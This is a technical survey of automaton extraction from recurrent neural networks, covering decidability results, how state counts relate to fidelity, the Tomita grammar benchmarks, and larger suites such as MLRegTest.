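Whether a ReLU network and an automaton are equivalent is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer correctly for every such pair. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The proof relies on an older result that networks of these units can simulate any computer program. With exact arithmetic, a single hidden value can store unlimited memory as the digits of a fraction. Marzouk and de la Higuera build a network over a one-symbol alphabet that gives the string of n symbols the weight 1/2^(n+1), as a simple one-state automaton does, until the simulated program halts. The network and the automaton are therefore equivalent exactly if the program never halts, which no general method can decide. A distance is 0 only between equivalent models,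 so a program that computed the distance would also decide equivalence.

The argument also applies to networks that accept or reject strings. If the network accepts only once the simulated program has halted, then the program runs forever exactly when the network matches the DFA that rejects every string.

Despite the EXP-hard result, it is easy to test all strings of 0s and 1s with at most 15 symbols. The result describes how difficulty grows with the number of digits in m, so a limit of a million symbols counts as a short input.

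If the weights that both models assign to strings are true probabilities, a program can enumerate the strings and add up their probabilities in each model. Once both totals reach 1 − c, every remaining string has a probability of at most c in each model, so its two probabilities differ by at most c. The assumption that the weights are probabilities is strong, because it is undecidable whether the weights a ReLU network assigns to strings sum to 1.

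Marzouk and de la Higuera stress that the NP-hardness also covers LSTMs, GRUs and networks that store each number in as few as two bits. But the network in their proof ignores which symbols it reads, so the weight it assigns to a string depends only on the string's length. The difficulty comes entirely from the probabilistic automaton, which encodes a logical formula by following many paths at once. The proof therefore does not show that comparing a network with a DFA is hard. Showing that requires a different network, such as one that reads a string of 0s and 1s as truth values and accepts it if they satisfy a given formula. Finding a string on which this network differs from the DFA that rejects everything means finding truth values that satisfy the formula.

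Marzouk and de la Higuera leave open whether one can decide if a DFA accepts exactly the strings to which a language model gives weight at least c. Their arguments seem to settle much of this question. If the weights are probabilities, at most 1/c strings can qualify, and the enumeration above finds them all. For ReLU networks in general, deciding this would also decide whether any string reaches the threshold, a problem they cite as undecidable.

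Real networks store each number in a fixed number of bits, so each network has finitely many hidden states and is equivalent to some DFA. The search through pairs of states could therefore in principle decide whether an extracted automaton matches the network. But a network with 50 hidden values of 32 bits each has 2^1600 possible hidden states, so the exact test is infeasible unless the network visits only a tiny fraction of them and someone can prove which ones.

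## What does the number of states tell?

Researchers report the size of an extracted automaton beside its fidelity for two reasons. The first is that smaller automata are easier to read. A reader can check the four-state table for strings without 000 in a minute, but would struggle to find a rule in the 431-state automaton that Muškardin extracted from a grammar 3 network. The second is that size can reveal an error when the target language is known. If the extracted automaton, once minimised, has a different number of states from the target's minimal DFA, it accepts a different language.

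An extracted automaton can have the right number of states and still recognize the wrong language. Over the symbols 0 and 1, for example, 24 languages have a two-state minimal DFA. At least one of the start state's two transitions must lead to the other state, which leaves three possible arrangements. The other state's transitions have four, and either state can be the accepting one, so there are 3 · 4 · 2 = 24 languages.

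### What to count

The number of states before minimisation depends on both the network and how the method divides up its hidden states, while the number after minimisation depends only on the language the automaton accepts. Omlin and Giles give an example with two hidden values, where they divide the range of each into three equal intervals to make nine cells. The network reaches only six of these cells, so the raw automaton has six states, and minimisation reduces them to the four needed to recognise strings without 000.

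*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026), on extracting small controllers from neural networks, lists raw states, raw transitions and reduced states separately. It also distinguishes exact reduction, which never changes the automaton's language, from merging states only because they behave the same in the sampled runs, which can change it.

A reader also has to take in the transitions. A complete DFA with n states and k symbols has n · k of them, so the largest Tomita automata have ten and the 13-state DFA for simple e-mail addresses has 494. A person can draw the e-mail DFA with far fewer arrows, though, because most letters and digits behave alike.

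That shortcut is not always available. The master's thesis *Explaining recurrent neural networks using rule extraction* (van der Wart, 2020) applied extraction to a network that detects botnet traffic, which comes from hijacked computers. Each input packet was described by 12 numbers, and van der Wart grouped the packets into 100 clusters to serve as the alphabet. A 42-state DFA over these symbols has 4,200 transitions, and the symbols have no familiar meaning that would help a reader group them.

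The thesis also tested weighted automata, which have a number on each transition and accept or reject an input by comparing their numerical output with a threshold. The best of them had five or six states and reached a fidelity of up to 99%, compared with 87% for the best DFA. But they seemed to have a transition for every symbol between every pair of states, which means 3,600 weights for six states. Van der Wart found them nearly impossible to interpret, although they would be much simpler than the 42-state DFA if judged by states alone.

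### Partitions that are too coarse or too fine

State merging, the method of Merrill and Tsilivis, can make either kind of error, depending on a tolerance κ that the researcher sets. It begins with a prefix tree, an automaton with one state for each distinct beginning of the strings in a sample. The network labels each state as accepting or rejecting. The method then merges two states if they have the same label and the cosine similarity of their hidden states is above 1 − κ. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

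On grammar 2 (10 repeated any number of times), a tolerance of 0.5 merged too much and left a two-state automaton that accepts only the empty string. At 0.4 the result was almost the minimal DFA. At 0.01 it was correct but had many redundant states, which minimisation reduced to two. The wrong automaton and the right one therefore both have two states in the paper's description. (The wrong one needs two only if its dead state counts, while the right one has two without it.)

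A method that starts with many clusters can also produce a coarse automaton. Merrill and Tsilivis ran k-means with 20 clusters on grammar 7 and got a minimised automaton with one state and 57% accuracy. It probably accepts every string, since such an automaton would score about 58% if half the test strings came from the language and the rest were random.

The prefix tree is the extreme case of a partition that is too fine. It classifies its sample perfectly but rejects every string of the language outside the sample. Minimisation cannot correct these errors because it preserves the tree's classification of every string, but merging states can, because it has to preserve only the classification of the sample.

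Weiss and colleagues cut each hidden value's range in two and obtained automata with more than 60,000 states, which probably have the same fault. Even their smallest networks had 2^50 cells, so almost every hidden state the search reached could have had its own cell. Weiss and colleagues suggest that this may be why the automata were so accurate on the strings they could read to the end. If every string over three letters had its own state, 60,000 states would run out among the strings of ten symbols. Such an automaton has no loops, which would explain why the extracted automata could read almost no strings of length 1,000. On the same networks, query learning returned small, accurate DFAs within 30 seconds.

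### Networks that need many states

A large automaton can result from the network's behavior rather than the extraction method. In query learning, the algorithm adds a state only when the network's outputs distinguish it from every existing state. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, any DFA that matches the network exactly must then have at least as many states as the proposed automaton. Hidden-state clustering gives no such bound, because it may split one state into several whose behavior differs only through errors in the transitions.

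The 134-state DFA from the e-mail network therefore shows that no DFA with fewer than 134 states can match the network exactly. But it is useless as a description of the network, since its accuracy on the training set was close to chance. Each new state corrects the proposal on at least one string, but agreement on the other strings may not improve. By the same reasoning, a DFA that exactly matches Muškardin's grammar 3 network needs at least 431 states, although the five-state DFA for the target language agrees with the network on almost all random strings.

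A DFA extracted from a network that has learned a non-regular language may never reach a final size. A DFA that handles balanced parentheses correctly up to depth d needs d + 2 states, one for each depth from 0 to d and a dead state. For the GRU trained on this language, going from depth 2 to depth 8 raised agreement on the training set from 87% to 99.98%, while an exact DFA grows only from four states to ten. Each further level adds one state, for as long as the network keeps counting.

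The size of an extracted automaton can vary a lot without much effect on fidelity, even when the target is small and regular. Weiss and colleagues trained three GRUs with 50 hidden values per layer on random languages whose minimal DFAs have ten states. Query learning reached its 30-second limit on all three and returned automata with 11, 11 and 155 states. Their average agreement with the networks was at least 99.8% at every length tested, so even the 155-state automaton must have agreed on more than 99% of the strings.

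### Size against fidelity

Neither fidelity nor size is enough alone, so researchers can plot one against the other for all the automata that a method returns. Van der Wart's results can be plotted this way for two implementations of the botnet detector. Fidelity here is the F1 score between the automaton and the network, averaged over the two classes, and each automaton has 100 transitions per state.

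| Network | Time limit for extraction | States | Transitions | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 second | 3 | 300 | 77% |
| First | 5 seconds | 10 | 1,000 | 84% |
| First | 20 seconds | 18 | 1,800 | 81% |
| First | 50 seconds | 36 | 3,600 | 84% |
| First | 75 seconds | 42 | 4,200 | 86% |
| Second | 5 seconds | 2 | 200 | 27% |
| Second | 15 seconds | 4 | 400 | 87% |
| Second | 150 seconds | 16 | 1,600 | 87% |
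| Second | 300 seconds | 39 | 3,900 | 87% |
| Second | 500 seconds | 73 | 7,300 | 76% |

An automaton is worth considering only if no smaller one has at least the same fidelity. For the first network, this leaves the automata with 3, 10 and 42 states. Going from 10 to 42 states adds two percentage points of fidelity and 3,200 transitions. For the second network, no larger automaton has higher fidelity than the one with four states. A paper that reported only the longest run would have given 73 states and 76% fidelity.

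### Rules for choosing an automaton

Omlin and Giles proposed the best-known rule for choosing a DFA. They split each hidden value's range into two intervals, extract and minimise a DFA, and check whether it classifies every training string correctly. If it does not, they try three intervals, then four, and so on, and keep the first DFA that passes. They justify this by Occam's razor, since large DFAs tend to fit the peculiarities of the training strings.

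They tested the rule on a random language with a ten-state minimal DFA. They trained 25 networks with eight hidden values on each of five training sets, and extracted DFAs with two to ten intervals. Among the DFAs that passed the check, the one extracted with the fewest intervals had the fewest states in every case. The table gives the average error rate against the target language on 1,000 random strings of length 1,000.

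| Training strings | Network | Smallest DFA that fits the training set | Other DFAs that fit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
| 700 | 7.68% | 0.92% | 6.79% |
| 300 | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |
| 100 | 47.47% | 37.38% | 40.82% |
| 50 | 60.24% | 41.70% | 40.97% |

The rule clearly works with 300 or more training strings. Omlin and Giles conclude that the smallest DFA always did best, which slightly overstates their results. With 50 training strings, the other DFAs do marginally better, though the confidence intervals overlap. With 100, the network and the smallest DFA are nearly equal on strings of up to 15 symbols, at 38.1% and 38.2%.

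The rule is designed to recover the target language, and the table reports only accuracy on that language. At 300 training strings, the smallest DFA makes about half as many errors as the network, so the two must disagree on at least 13% of the strings on average. The larger DFAs have almost the same error rate as the network. They may be reproducing its errors, which would make them more faithful to it than the smallest DFA, but Omlin and Giles did not measure fidelity. A researcher who wants to describe the network could keep their procedure but replace the training labels with the network's classifications of new strings.

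The rule also depends on small networks. Dividing each of eight hidden values into two intervals makes 256 cells, and dividing each into ten makes 100 million, though the search visits only some of them. With 50 hidden values, even the first step produces automata with tens of thousands of states.

State merging does not need the number of states or clusters in advance, but the user must choose the tolerance κ instead. Merrill and Tsilivis give a theoretical reason for choosing a small tolerance. In the simple recurrent networks they use, hidden values lie between −1 and 1 and tend towards these limits with long training. Two hidden states of 100 values, each −1 or 1, have a cosine similarity of at most 0.98 if they differ anywhere. If their similarity is above 0.99, as κ = 0.01 requires, they must therefore be identical. Merrill and Tsilivis prove that two hidden states this similar also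 share the same limit when they are only close to their limits. For 100 values and κ = 0.01, each hidden state, scaled to length 1, may be up to about 0.029 away from its limit.

With this tolerance and 300 sample strings, state merging found the correct DFA for grammars 1 to 6 in all five runs. For grammar 7, it succeeded in three of five runs, with an average accuracy of 99.62%. Grammar 5 needed only about 25 strings. More strings generally made the final automaton smaller, because a larger sample contains more of the evidence that allows correct merges. For grammar 7, the method first reached the minimal size with 135 strings but still missed it in some runs with 500.

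Query learning usually stops at a limit on time or size and keeps the last proposed DFA. Weiss and colleagues introduced such limits because extraction from some networks produced DFAs with more than 30,000 states. They also always return the shortest counterexample available, since long ones often made the DFA much larger without improving it elsewhere. A time limit controls size only crudely, because the result depends on the speed of the network and the computer. For example, extraction from Van der Wart's second network took nearly ten times as long as from the first.

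A researcher can also fix the automaton's size before extracting it. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for networks that choose actions with incomplete information. It trains a second network, whose memory can take only a set number of values, to imitate the first. This avoids the exponential growth in states that comes from rounding each hidden value separately. Because the researcher chooses the size, we can learn about the original network only from the fidelity reached at several sizes.

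### How the number of states changes during training

The count can also show changes in a network that its accuracy does not. Merrill and Tsilivis kept training networks that had already reached perfect accuracy. For grammars 1 to 6, the number of states after merging but before minimisation kept falling, apart from some sudden rises. For grammar 6, they compared the network after 2 and after 20 passes. Both versions had perfect accuracy on held-out strings, but state merging needed far fewer sample strings to find the correct DFA from the later one.

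Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) give a more detailed account in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, where they extracted an automaton after every pass. Their task, streaming parity, is to say whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, which takes two states. They trained a network with 100 hidden values on all strings of up to ten symbols. They gave each string its own state, then merged two states if the strings' hidden states were closer than 1% of the standard deviation of all hidden states.

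At first the automaton had few states and arbitrary outputs, because the initial weights were small. It then grew into a complete tree that fitted each training string separately. A tree with a separate state for every string of up to ten symbols has 2,047 states. Once the training error reached zero, states merged until every transition led back to an existing state. The error then fell for strings of all lengths simultaneously, and the trained network also handled strings of 10,000 symbols.

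Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging by continuity, meaning that similar hidden states give similar outputs. If two strings need the same outputs after every continuation and the network is right on only one of them, training can reduce the error by moving the other string's hidden state towards that of the correct one. All 103,460 pairs that merged did need the same outputs after every continuation. The theory also predicts that merging requires enough training data and small initial weights, and that short strings often stay separate. In line with this, the final automaton had far more than two states, and minimisation reduced it to the two-state DFA. Redundant states are therefore not evidence that the network has learned the wrong rule.

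Such counts depend on the threshold distance below which two hidden states count as one. If all hidden states moved closer together, the count would fall even if the network computed in the same way. Van Rossem and Saxe ruled this out for the recurrent network by showing that the average distance between hidden states never decreased. Their measurements on a transformer trained on modular subtraction are more sensitive to the threshold, since a much larger or smaller one gave either a single state or the maximum number throughout training. With the chosen threshold, states merged in the attention matrix (the weights with which the transformer combines positions) but not in the hidden layer.

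### Do people understand extracted automata?

The number of states measures the size of an automaton's description. The case for small automata rests on the assumption that people understand them better, but a limited search found no study that tested this on readers. Van der Wart's thesis describes its assessment of readability as subjective and concludes that even the smaller automata were too complex to explain the botnet detector as a whole, though they might help someone trace a single prediction. An experiment could test the assumption by giving people automata of different sizes and comparing how well they predict the network's answers on new strings.

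## How well do extraction methods do on the Tomita grammars, and can the test still separate them?

Most papers that use the Tomita grammars introduce a new extraction method and try it on one kind of network. In their 2018 comparison, Wang and colleagues instead kept the method fixed, using k-means clustering of hidden states, and varied the network.

### One method, five kinds of network

They trained seven network variants on each of the seven grammars. These were Elman and second-order networks, each with either sigmoid or tanh, plus MI-RNNs, LSTMs and GRUs. For any one grammar, all variants had roughly the same number of weights. With the 30,100 weights used for grammar 5, a second-order network has 100 hidden values and a GRU has about 99.

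For each pair of variant and grammar, they trained the network ten times, each time from a different random initial hidden state, until it classified every training string correctly. They then clustered the hidden states with every number of clusters from 3 to 15, which gave 10 × 13 = 130 extractions per pair and 6,370 in total.

They report the mean accuracy and success rate of the 130 automata. An automaton counts as a success if it classifies all the test strings correctly, even if it differs from the true one.

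On grammars 2 and 4, accuracy rose with the number of clusters for every type of network and ended at or near 100%. Second-order networks needed the fewest clusters to reach that level. On grammar 5, the automata from Elman networks, LSTMs and GRUs were much worse than those from the other networks. Only second-order networks and MI-RNNs gave any correct automata for grammars 5 and 6.

Wang and colleagues write in their discussion of accuracy that only second-order networks reached 100% on grammar 5, but in their discussion of success rates they also include the MI-RNN. The two statements are consistent if the accuracy figures are averages over the ten networks, since a few correct automata would not raise the average to 100%.

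### Nearly perfect and usually wrong

Accuracy and the share of correct automata differ most on grammar 2, the strings made by repeating 10. The automata extracted from Elman networks were close to 100% accurate, but only about 10% of them were correct.

Grammar 2 accepts only seven strings of 2 to 14 symbols, so an automaton that rejects every string misclassifies only those seven. The same automaton does far worse on grammars that accept more strings. The next table gives its accuracy on all strings of the lengths that Wang and colleagues used.

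| Grammar | Lengths | Accepted strings | All strings | Accuracy of an automaton that rejects everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–14 | 14 | 32,766 | 99.96% |
| 2 | 2–14 | 7 | 32,764 | 99.98% |
| 3, "followed by" | 4–12 | 2,232 | 8,176 | 72.7% |
| 4 | 3–12 | 3,728 | 8,184 | 54.4% |
| 5 | 4–12 | 2,728 | 8,176 | 66.6% |
| 6 | 3–12 | 2,728 | 8,184 | 66.7% |
| 7 | 1–16 | 3,212 | 131,070 | 97.5% |

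The table bears on their main finding, that mean accuracy falls as the entropy of the grammar rises for every type except second-order networks and MI-RNNs. A failed extraction misclassifies almost no test strings on grammars 1, 2 and 7, the lowest-entropy class, but can misclassify a third or more on the others. So mean accuracy would fall from the lowest-entropy class to the other two even if extraction failed equally often on every grammar. This assumes that the test sets kept roughly the natural shares of accepted strings. Wang and colleagues mention adding copies of accepted strings for grammars 1, 2 and 7, but only in the training sets.

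Success rates do not have this problem, and they follow the complexity classes much less closely. Every network did best on grammar 1. On the other low-complexity grammars, success rates rarely exceeded 50%.

A success rate of 50% is hard to interpret because the 130 extractions come from only ten training runs, each with 13 cluster settings. Half of the networks might yield the correct automaton at every setting, or all ten might yield it only with nine or more clusters (7 of the 13 settings, or 54%). For grammars 3 and 7, if each of the five states needs its own cluster, extraction can't succeed with three or four clusters, so no network can score above 85%. Listing success rates separately for each number of clusters would remove the ambiguity.

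### Why clustering fails on the counting grammars

Grammars 5 and 6 both require counting. Grammar 5 depends on whether counts are even or odd, and grammar 6 depends on remainders modulo 3. Wang and colleagues suspect that the failures come from how a network combines its memory with the next symbol. A second-order network multiplies the two, an MI-RNN does something close to that, and an Elman network adds them.

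Tracking whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd is a smaller task that shows why this could matter. A second-order network with tanh can do it with a single hidden value that is close to 1 when the count is even and close to −1 when it is odd. Reading a 0 keeps the sign and reading a 1 reverses it. The hidden states therefore form two clusters, one for each state of the DFA.

An Elman network can't do this with one value, since a weighted sum followed by a threshold cannot compute "exactly one of the two". It can manage with two values, a and b, which start at 0. Let x be 1 if the next symbol is 1 and 0 otherwise:

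new a = 1 if a + b − x > 0.5, otherwise 0

new b = 1 if x − a − b > 0.5, otherwise 0

The count is odd whenever a + b = 1, but the network now represents "odd" in two places, as (1, 0) if the last symbol was a 0 and as (0, 1) if it was a 1. The two DFA states therefore become three clusters. Tracking both 0s and 1s this way, as grammar 5 requires, takes seven clusters for four states.

Seven clusters is within the range of 3 to 15, so the extra clusters alone do not explain why the Elman networks never gave a correct automaton. Trained networks are also messier than this construction. For LSTMs and GRUs, Wang and colleagues suggest that states need not lie in separate regions, because the gates may act as decoders that tell them apart. K-means groups points by distance, so it would miss such states.

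### Later methods

A method can recover grammars 5 and 6 from a GRU only if the GRU has learned them. Weiss and colleagues showed in the same year that GRUs can learn both and that another method can extract them. They trained one GRU per grammar, each with two layers of 100 hidden values. Their query learning method returned the correct DFA for all seven grammars in under two seconds each. The training sets were small. For example, the set for grammar 2 had 613 strings, eight of them in the language.

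Their method starts with all hidden states in one group and splits a group only when the network's own answers show that two strings in it need different states, whereas k-means groups hidden states by distance. The first split creates many groups at once so that the search does not stop at a small but wrong automaton. Each later split adds only one group, using a support vector machine, a classifier that can draw curved boundaries. Together, the two results suggest that clustering was at fault for the GRU results on grammars 5 and 6, but they do not quite prove it because the networks differed in depth and training data.

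Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, took a different route. They study networks that choose actions, such as players of Atari games, and they treat each grammar as a game with two actions, accept and reject. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a GRU, here with ten hidden values.
2. Train a second network to compress the hidden state into a short code and rebuild it. The code has 8 or 16 units, and each unit can only be −1, 0 or 1.
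3. Insert the second network into the GRU, so that its memory has to pass through the code after every symbol. If performance drops, train the combined network further to match the original's output probabilities.
4. Run the combined network, treat each code that occurs as a state, and minimise the result.

For grammars 1 to 4 and 7, this gave automata with 13 to 107 states, which minimisation reduced to the correct two to five. The counting grammars again caused the trouble:

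| Grammar | Accuracy of the GRU | Units in the code | States before minimisation | States after | Accuracy of the automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 8 | 192 | 115 | 96% |
| 5 | 100% | 16 | 316 | 4 | 100% |
| 6 | 99% | 8 | 100 | 12 | 98% |
| 6 | 99% | 16 | 518 | 11 | 99% |

Koul and colleagues write that they recovered the minimal machine in every case except grammar 6, but their 115-state automaton for grammar 5 is not minimal either. The two failures have different causes. For grammar 5, the extraction was at fault, because the GRU made no errors on the test strings and a longer code fixed the problem. The shorter code had eight units with three values each, which allow 6,561 combinations. That is far more than the four states needed, so the code was large enough but training organised it poorly. For grammar 6, the GRU made an error on the 100 test strings, and the 11-state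 automaton is as accurate as the GRU. A network that has not quite learned to count modulo 3 may need more than three states.

Dong and colleagues also cluster hidden states, but instead of turning each cluster into a state, they record the sequence of clusters the network visits on each training string and learn a probabilistic automaton from these sequences. To classify a new string, they run the network on it and feed the resulting cluster sequence to the automaton, which returns the more probable label. The automaton never reads the string itself, and the network has already done most of the computation needed to classify it, so the automaton's scores don't measure the same thing as those of a DFA that reads 0s and 1s.

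Their networks, LSTMs and GRUs with 512 hidden values, reached at least 98.7% test accuracy on five of the grammars, but only about 75% on grammar 5 and 64% to 66% on grammar 6. If the test strings are uniformly random at lengths 1, 4, 7 and so on up to 28, as Dong and colleagues describe, a network that rejects everything would score about 75% on grammar 5 and 67% on grammar 6. The networks had learned almost nothing about either language. The extracted models still had fidelity of 99% (LSTM) and 96% (GRU) on grammar 5, and 86% and 88% on grammar 6, so a paper that reported only fidelity would count grammar 5 as a success.

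In 2022, Merrill and Tsilivis's state-merging method recovered the exact automaton in 33 of 35 runs, with both failures on grammar 7. Slimi and colleagues (2025) extracted lattice automata, whose transitions can carry sets of values, such as intervals, instead of single symbols. They reported scores of 100% on both the original grammars and "Tomita 2.0", a variant with real numbers as inputs, but the difficulty of their test is unknown. If the variant keeps the small automata of the original, it also requires finding the right boundaries between input values, but it does not require more memory.

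### Why scores from different papers do not line up

In the original paper by Weiss and colleagues, their query learning method recovered all seven grammars. When Dong and colleagues ran it on their own networks, its automata were 100% accurate only on grammars 3, 4 and 7, so it recovered at most three. It missed even grammar 1, where its automaton agreed with the network on every test string, including the two the network got wrong. That automaton had perfect fidelity on the test strings but was only 98.7% accurate, so it did not recover the grammar.

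The figures for grammar 2 in that comparison cannot all be right. On the 160 test strings, the network made one error and the query-learning automaton made three, so they must have disagreed on at least two strings, but the reported fidelity of 0.9938 corresponds to only one disagreement.

The papers differ in almost every part of the set-up:

| Paper | Networks | Training strings | How the automata were judged |
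|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | seven variants, 1,220 to 30,100 weights | up to 12, 14 or 16 symbols | held-out strings of the same lengths |
| Weiss and colleagues | one GRU per grammar, two layers of 100 values | 613 to 3,511 strings, up to 22 symbols | comparison with the target grammar |
| Koul and colleagues | one GRU per grammar, 10 values | 1 to 50 symbols, half of them accepted | 100 strings, and comparison with the minimal DFA |
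| Dong and colleagues | one LSTM and one GRU per grammar, 512 values | 619 to 3,791 strings, up to 22 symbols | 156 to 947 strings, up to 28 symbols |
| Merrill and Tsilivis | simple recurrent networks, five runs | 100,000 strings of 100 symbols | correct DFAs out of five runs, and accuracy |

The papers do not all use the same language for grammar 3. Weiss and colleagues define it by a regular expression, which Dong and colleagues repeat. The expression excludes 100110, so it describes Tomita's original language, but the wording of Wang and colleagues allows that string. Merrill and Tsilivis credit their version to Weiss and colleagues, but their description fits the language of Wang and colleagues. Koul and colleagues' wording fits either language, and their five-state automaton does not show which one they used, because both need five states.

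The papers also differ in how they tuned their methods. Weiss and colleagues used one setting throughout, Wang and colleagues averaged over 13, and Koul and colleagues reported results for two. Dong and colleagues raised the number of clusters until fidelity reached 99% or 400 seconds had passed. An average over settings will look worse than the best single setting, even if the methods are equally good.

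Marzouk, who compared extraction methods in 2020, traces the problem to the two stages of each experiment. A researcher first trains a network and then extracts an automaton from it, so the final score also depends on the training strings, the starting weights and the training algorithm. He argues that measuring a success rate properly requires repeating both stages many times.

He also gives a theoretical reason why a score always depends partly on the researcher's choice of training strings. Training a network on labelled strings and then extracting a DFA is a way of learning a DFA from examples. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient procedure can do this for every regular language and every distribution of strings, because such a procedure could be used to break RSA encryption. Any combination of network and extraction method must therefore fail on some distributions.

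Marzouk proposes building the training set around the states of the target DFA instead of using random strings. The method generates several prefixes that lead to each state, attaches random suffixes, and balances the set so that it shows the difference between every pair of states. This should help a network keep the states apart, but it requires knowing the target DFA, which is rarely possible for real data, though it is for the Tomita grammars.

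### Is the suite saturated?

Extraction methods have largely solved the Tomita grammars when the task is exact recovery from a well-trained network. Query learning recovered all seven in 2018, and the failures since then mostly involve settings that another run corrected or networks that had not learned the language. Recovering all seven therefore doesn't show that a new method is better than the old ones.

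A perfect record is also weaker evidence than it looks when there is only one network per grammar. A method that fails on 35% of networks would still recover all seven grammars about one time in twenty (0.65^7 = 0.049). Muškardin got a two-state automaton for grammar 7 with the program of Weiss and colleagues, which suggests that such failures occur.

The suite is still useful for catching mistakes. The correct DFAs are small and a run takes seconds, so if a method can't extract a five-state DFA from a network that has clearly learned it, its designers should find the fault before they try anything larger. The check becomes useful again whenever researchers move to a new kind of network. Adriaensen and Maene, for instance, had to decide which numbers in a transformer to treat as its state, and such a decision is easy to test on a small language with a known DFA.

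Grammars 5 and 6 are still the most informative of the seven. The failures of k-means on Elman networks, LSTMs and GRUs were all on these two grammars, as were both failures of Koul and colleagues. These are also the two grammars that Dong and colleagues' networks did not learn. On both, an automaton that rejects every string is right on only about two thirds of strings. An average over all seven grammars hides most of this, because four or five easy languages raise it.

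Marzouk concludes from his experiments that clustering works best on networks that generalise well, and he conjectures that this holds for all smooth, well-generalising networks, not only those trained on regular languages. If he is right, an extraction score on grammar 5 or 6 depends as much on the network as on the method. To separate the two effects, a researcher has to apply several methods to the same trained networks. Wang and colleagues varied the network, while Dong and colleagues varied the method but used networks that had failed to learn the two grammars that matter most.

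The suite can also still rank methods by the number of strings, queries or seconds they need. These counts may differ widely even between two methods that both recover every grammar, and unlike accuracy they are not limited to 100%. Merrill and Tsilivis, for instance, needed several times as many sample strings for grammar 7 as for grammar 5. The counts are comparable only on the same networks, and publishing the trained weights along with the scores would make such comparisons possible.

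## Which larger test suites exist, and how does extraction fare on them?

Three sources provide harder tests than the Tomita grammars. Random generators can supply any number of automata, and MLRegTest contains 1,800 regular languages. In TAYSIR, a 2023 contest, teams extracted models from networks that the organisers had trained.

### Randomly generated automata

Weiss and colleagues generated 54 random languages over three or five symbols, whose minimal DFAs have five or ten states. They trained a two-layer network on each, either an LSTM or a GRU, and gave their query learning method 30 seconds per network. They report that it arrived at exactly the target language in 36 cases. Their results also list 36 automata with as many states as the target. These are presumably the same ones, and they break down like this, with six networks in each cell:

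| Hidden-state size | 5 states, 3 symbols | 5 states, 5 symbols | 10 states, 3 symbols | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 8 of 18 |
| 100 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 11 of 18 |
| 500 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 of 18 |

Two of the other 18 automata were too small, and in their groups the average agreement between automata and networks fell to about 93%. The remaining 16 were too large, seven of them by a single state. In the groups without a too-small automaton, average agreement was at least 99.7% at every string length, so most of the automata that were not recovered exactly still agreed closely with their networks.

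The largest networks did best, perhaps because they learned the languages better. The 30-second time limit probably helped too, because a larger network takes longer to answer each query, so the search finds fewer of its errors. Ten of the 36 automata came from runs that hit the limit, seven of them on networks of size 500. Those runs had reached a DFA of the right size but had not finished checking it. With more time, some might have found a counterexample and moved on to a larger automaton, as happened with Muškardin's grammar 3 network.

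Random DFAs lack much of what makes a language hard. If every transition of a ten-state DFA leads to a randomly chosen state, two runs in different states have a one-in-ten chance of reaching the same state on the next symbol. The influence of an early symbol therefore usually fades, whereas in grammar 5 it never does. If half of its states accept, such a DFA also accepts about half of all strings, whereas grammar 7 and balanced parentheses are awkward to test because they accept so few.

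In *MLRegTest*, van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues (2024) tested random generation by drawing 10,000 automata for each combination of 1 to 20 states and 1 to 10 symbols. They included each possible transition, and made each state accepting, with probability one half. On average, 87.6% of the automata recognised strictly local languages, which can be defined by a list of forbidden blocks. Grammar 4, for example, forbids only 000. Strictly local languages are one of the simplest classes, and the paper advises against using random generation to produce test languages.

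Their figure does not apply to random DFAs. Their machines are nondeterministic and can be in several states at once, so most strings reach an accepting state. Under their definition, the DFA for a strictly local language must have a rejecting dead state unless the language contains every string, and only about 2% of DFAs with five states, three symbols and uniformly random transitions have one. The nondeterministic generator therefore produces almost only strictly local languages and the random DFA generator almost none, so neither gives a broad sample of regular languages.

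*In-Context Language Learning* (2024) introduced RegBench, a newer suite that also uses random automata. In that paper, a model has to infer a regular language from 10 to 20 example strings in its prompt. According to *ZeroS* (2026), the automata have 4 to 12 states and alphabets of 4 to 18 symbols, and the score is the share of the model's next-symbol predictions that the automaton allows. The test does not require extracting an automaton, although the correct one is available for every problem.

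### MLRegTest

Van der Poel and colleagues instead designed MLRegTest to cover 16 classes of languages, which differ in the kind of pieces a rule refers to and in how the rule combines them. A piece can be a block of adjacent symbols, a sequence of symbols with gaps allowed, or a block that appears when all symbols outside a chosen set are ignored. Grammar 4 forbids the block 000, and Grammar 7 forbids the gapped sequence 1, 0, 1, 0.

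| How the rule uses the pieces | Example | Languages | Average network accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids some pieces | no *aa* | 330 | 83.8% |
| Requires at least one of several pieces | contains *aa* | 330 | 83.2% |
| Combines such conditions with "and", "or" and "not" | if *aa* occurs, so does *ab* | 570 | 85.0% |
| Counts pieces up to a limit, or uses other first-order logic | *aa* occurs at least twice | 510 | 83.7% |
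| Counts modulo a number, alone or with another rule | an even number of *a*'s | 60 | 77.5% |

The alphabets have 4, 16 or 64 symbols. The minimal DFAs have between 2 and 613 states, with a median of 11. Software checked that each language belongs to its class and not to a simpler one.

Every language comes with up to 100,000 training strings of 20 to 29 symbols and four test sets. Half the strings in each set are accepted. Two test sets contain random strings, one of 20 to 29 symbols and one of 31 to 50. The other two use the same length ranges but consist of border pairs, which are two strings one edit apart with opposite labels. No test string appears in the training data.

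Van der Poel and colleagues trained 21,600 networks, one for each combination of language, network type (simple recurrent network, GRU, LSTM or transformer) and three training set sizes. Their average accuracy was 94.4% on short random strings and 88.8% on long ones, but only 78.1% on short border pairs and 73.4% on long ones. Accuracy was about 15 points lower on border pairs than on random strings, and about 5 points lower on long strings than on short ones. GRUs did best, with 84.5% on short border pairs and 84.6% on long ones, although they had the fewest weights.

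These averages can overstate how often the networks separated the pairs correctly, because a network that gives both strings of a pair the same answer still gets one right. If a network gets both strings right in a share c of the pairs and both wrong in a share w, its accuracy is 1/2 + (c − w)/2. At 73.4%, c exceeds w by about 47 percentage points, so the networks got both strings right in between 47% and 73% of the long pairs.

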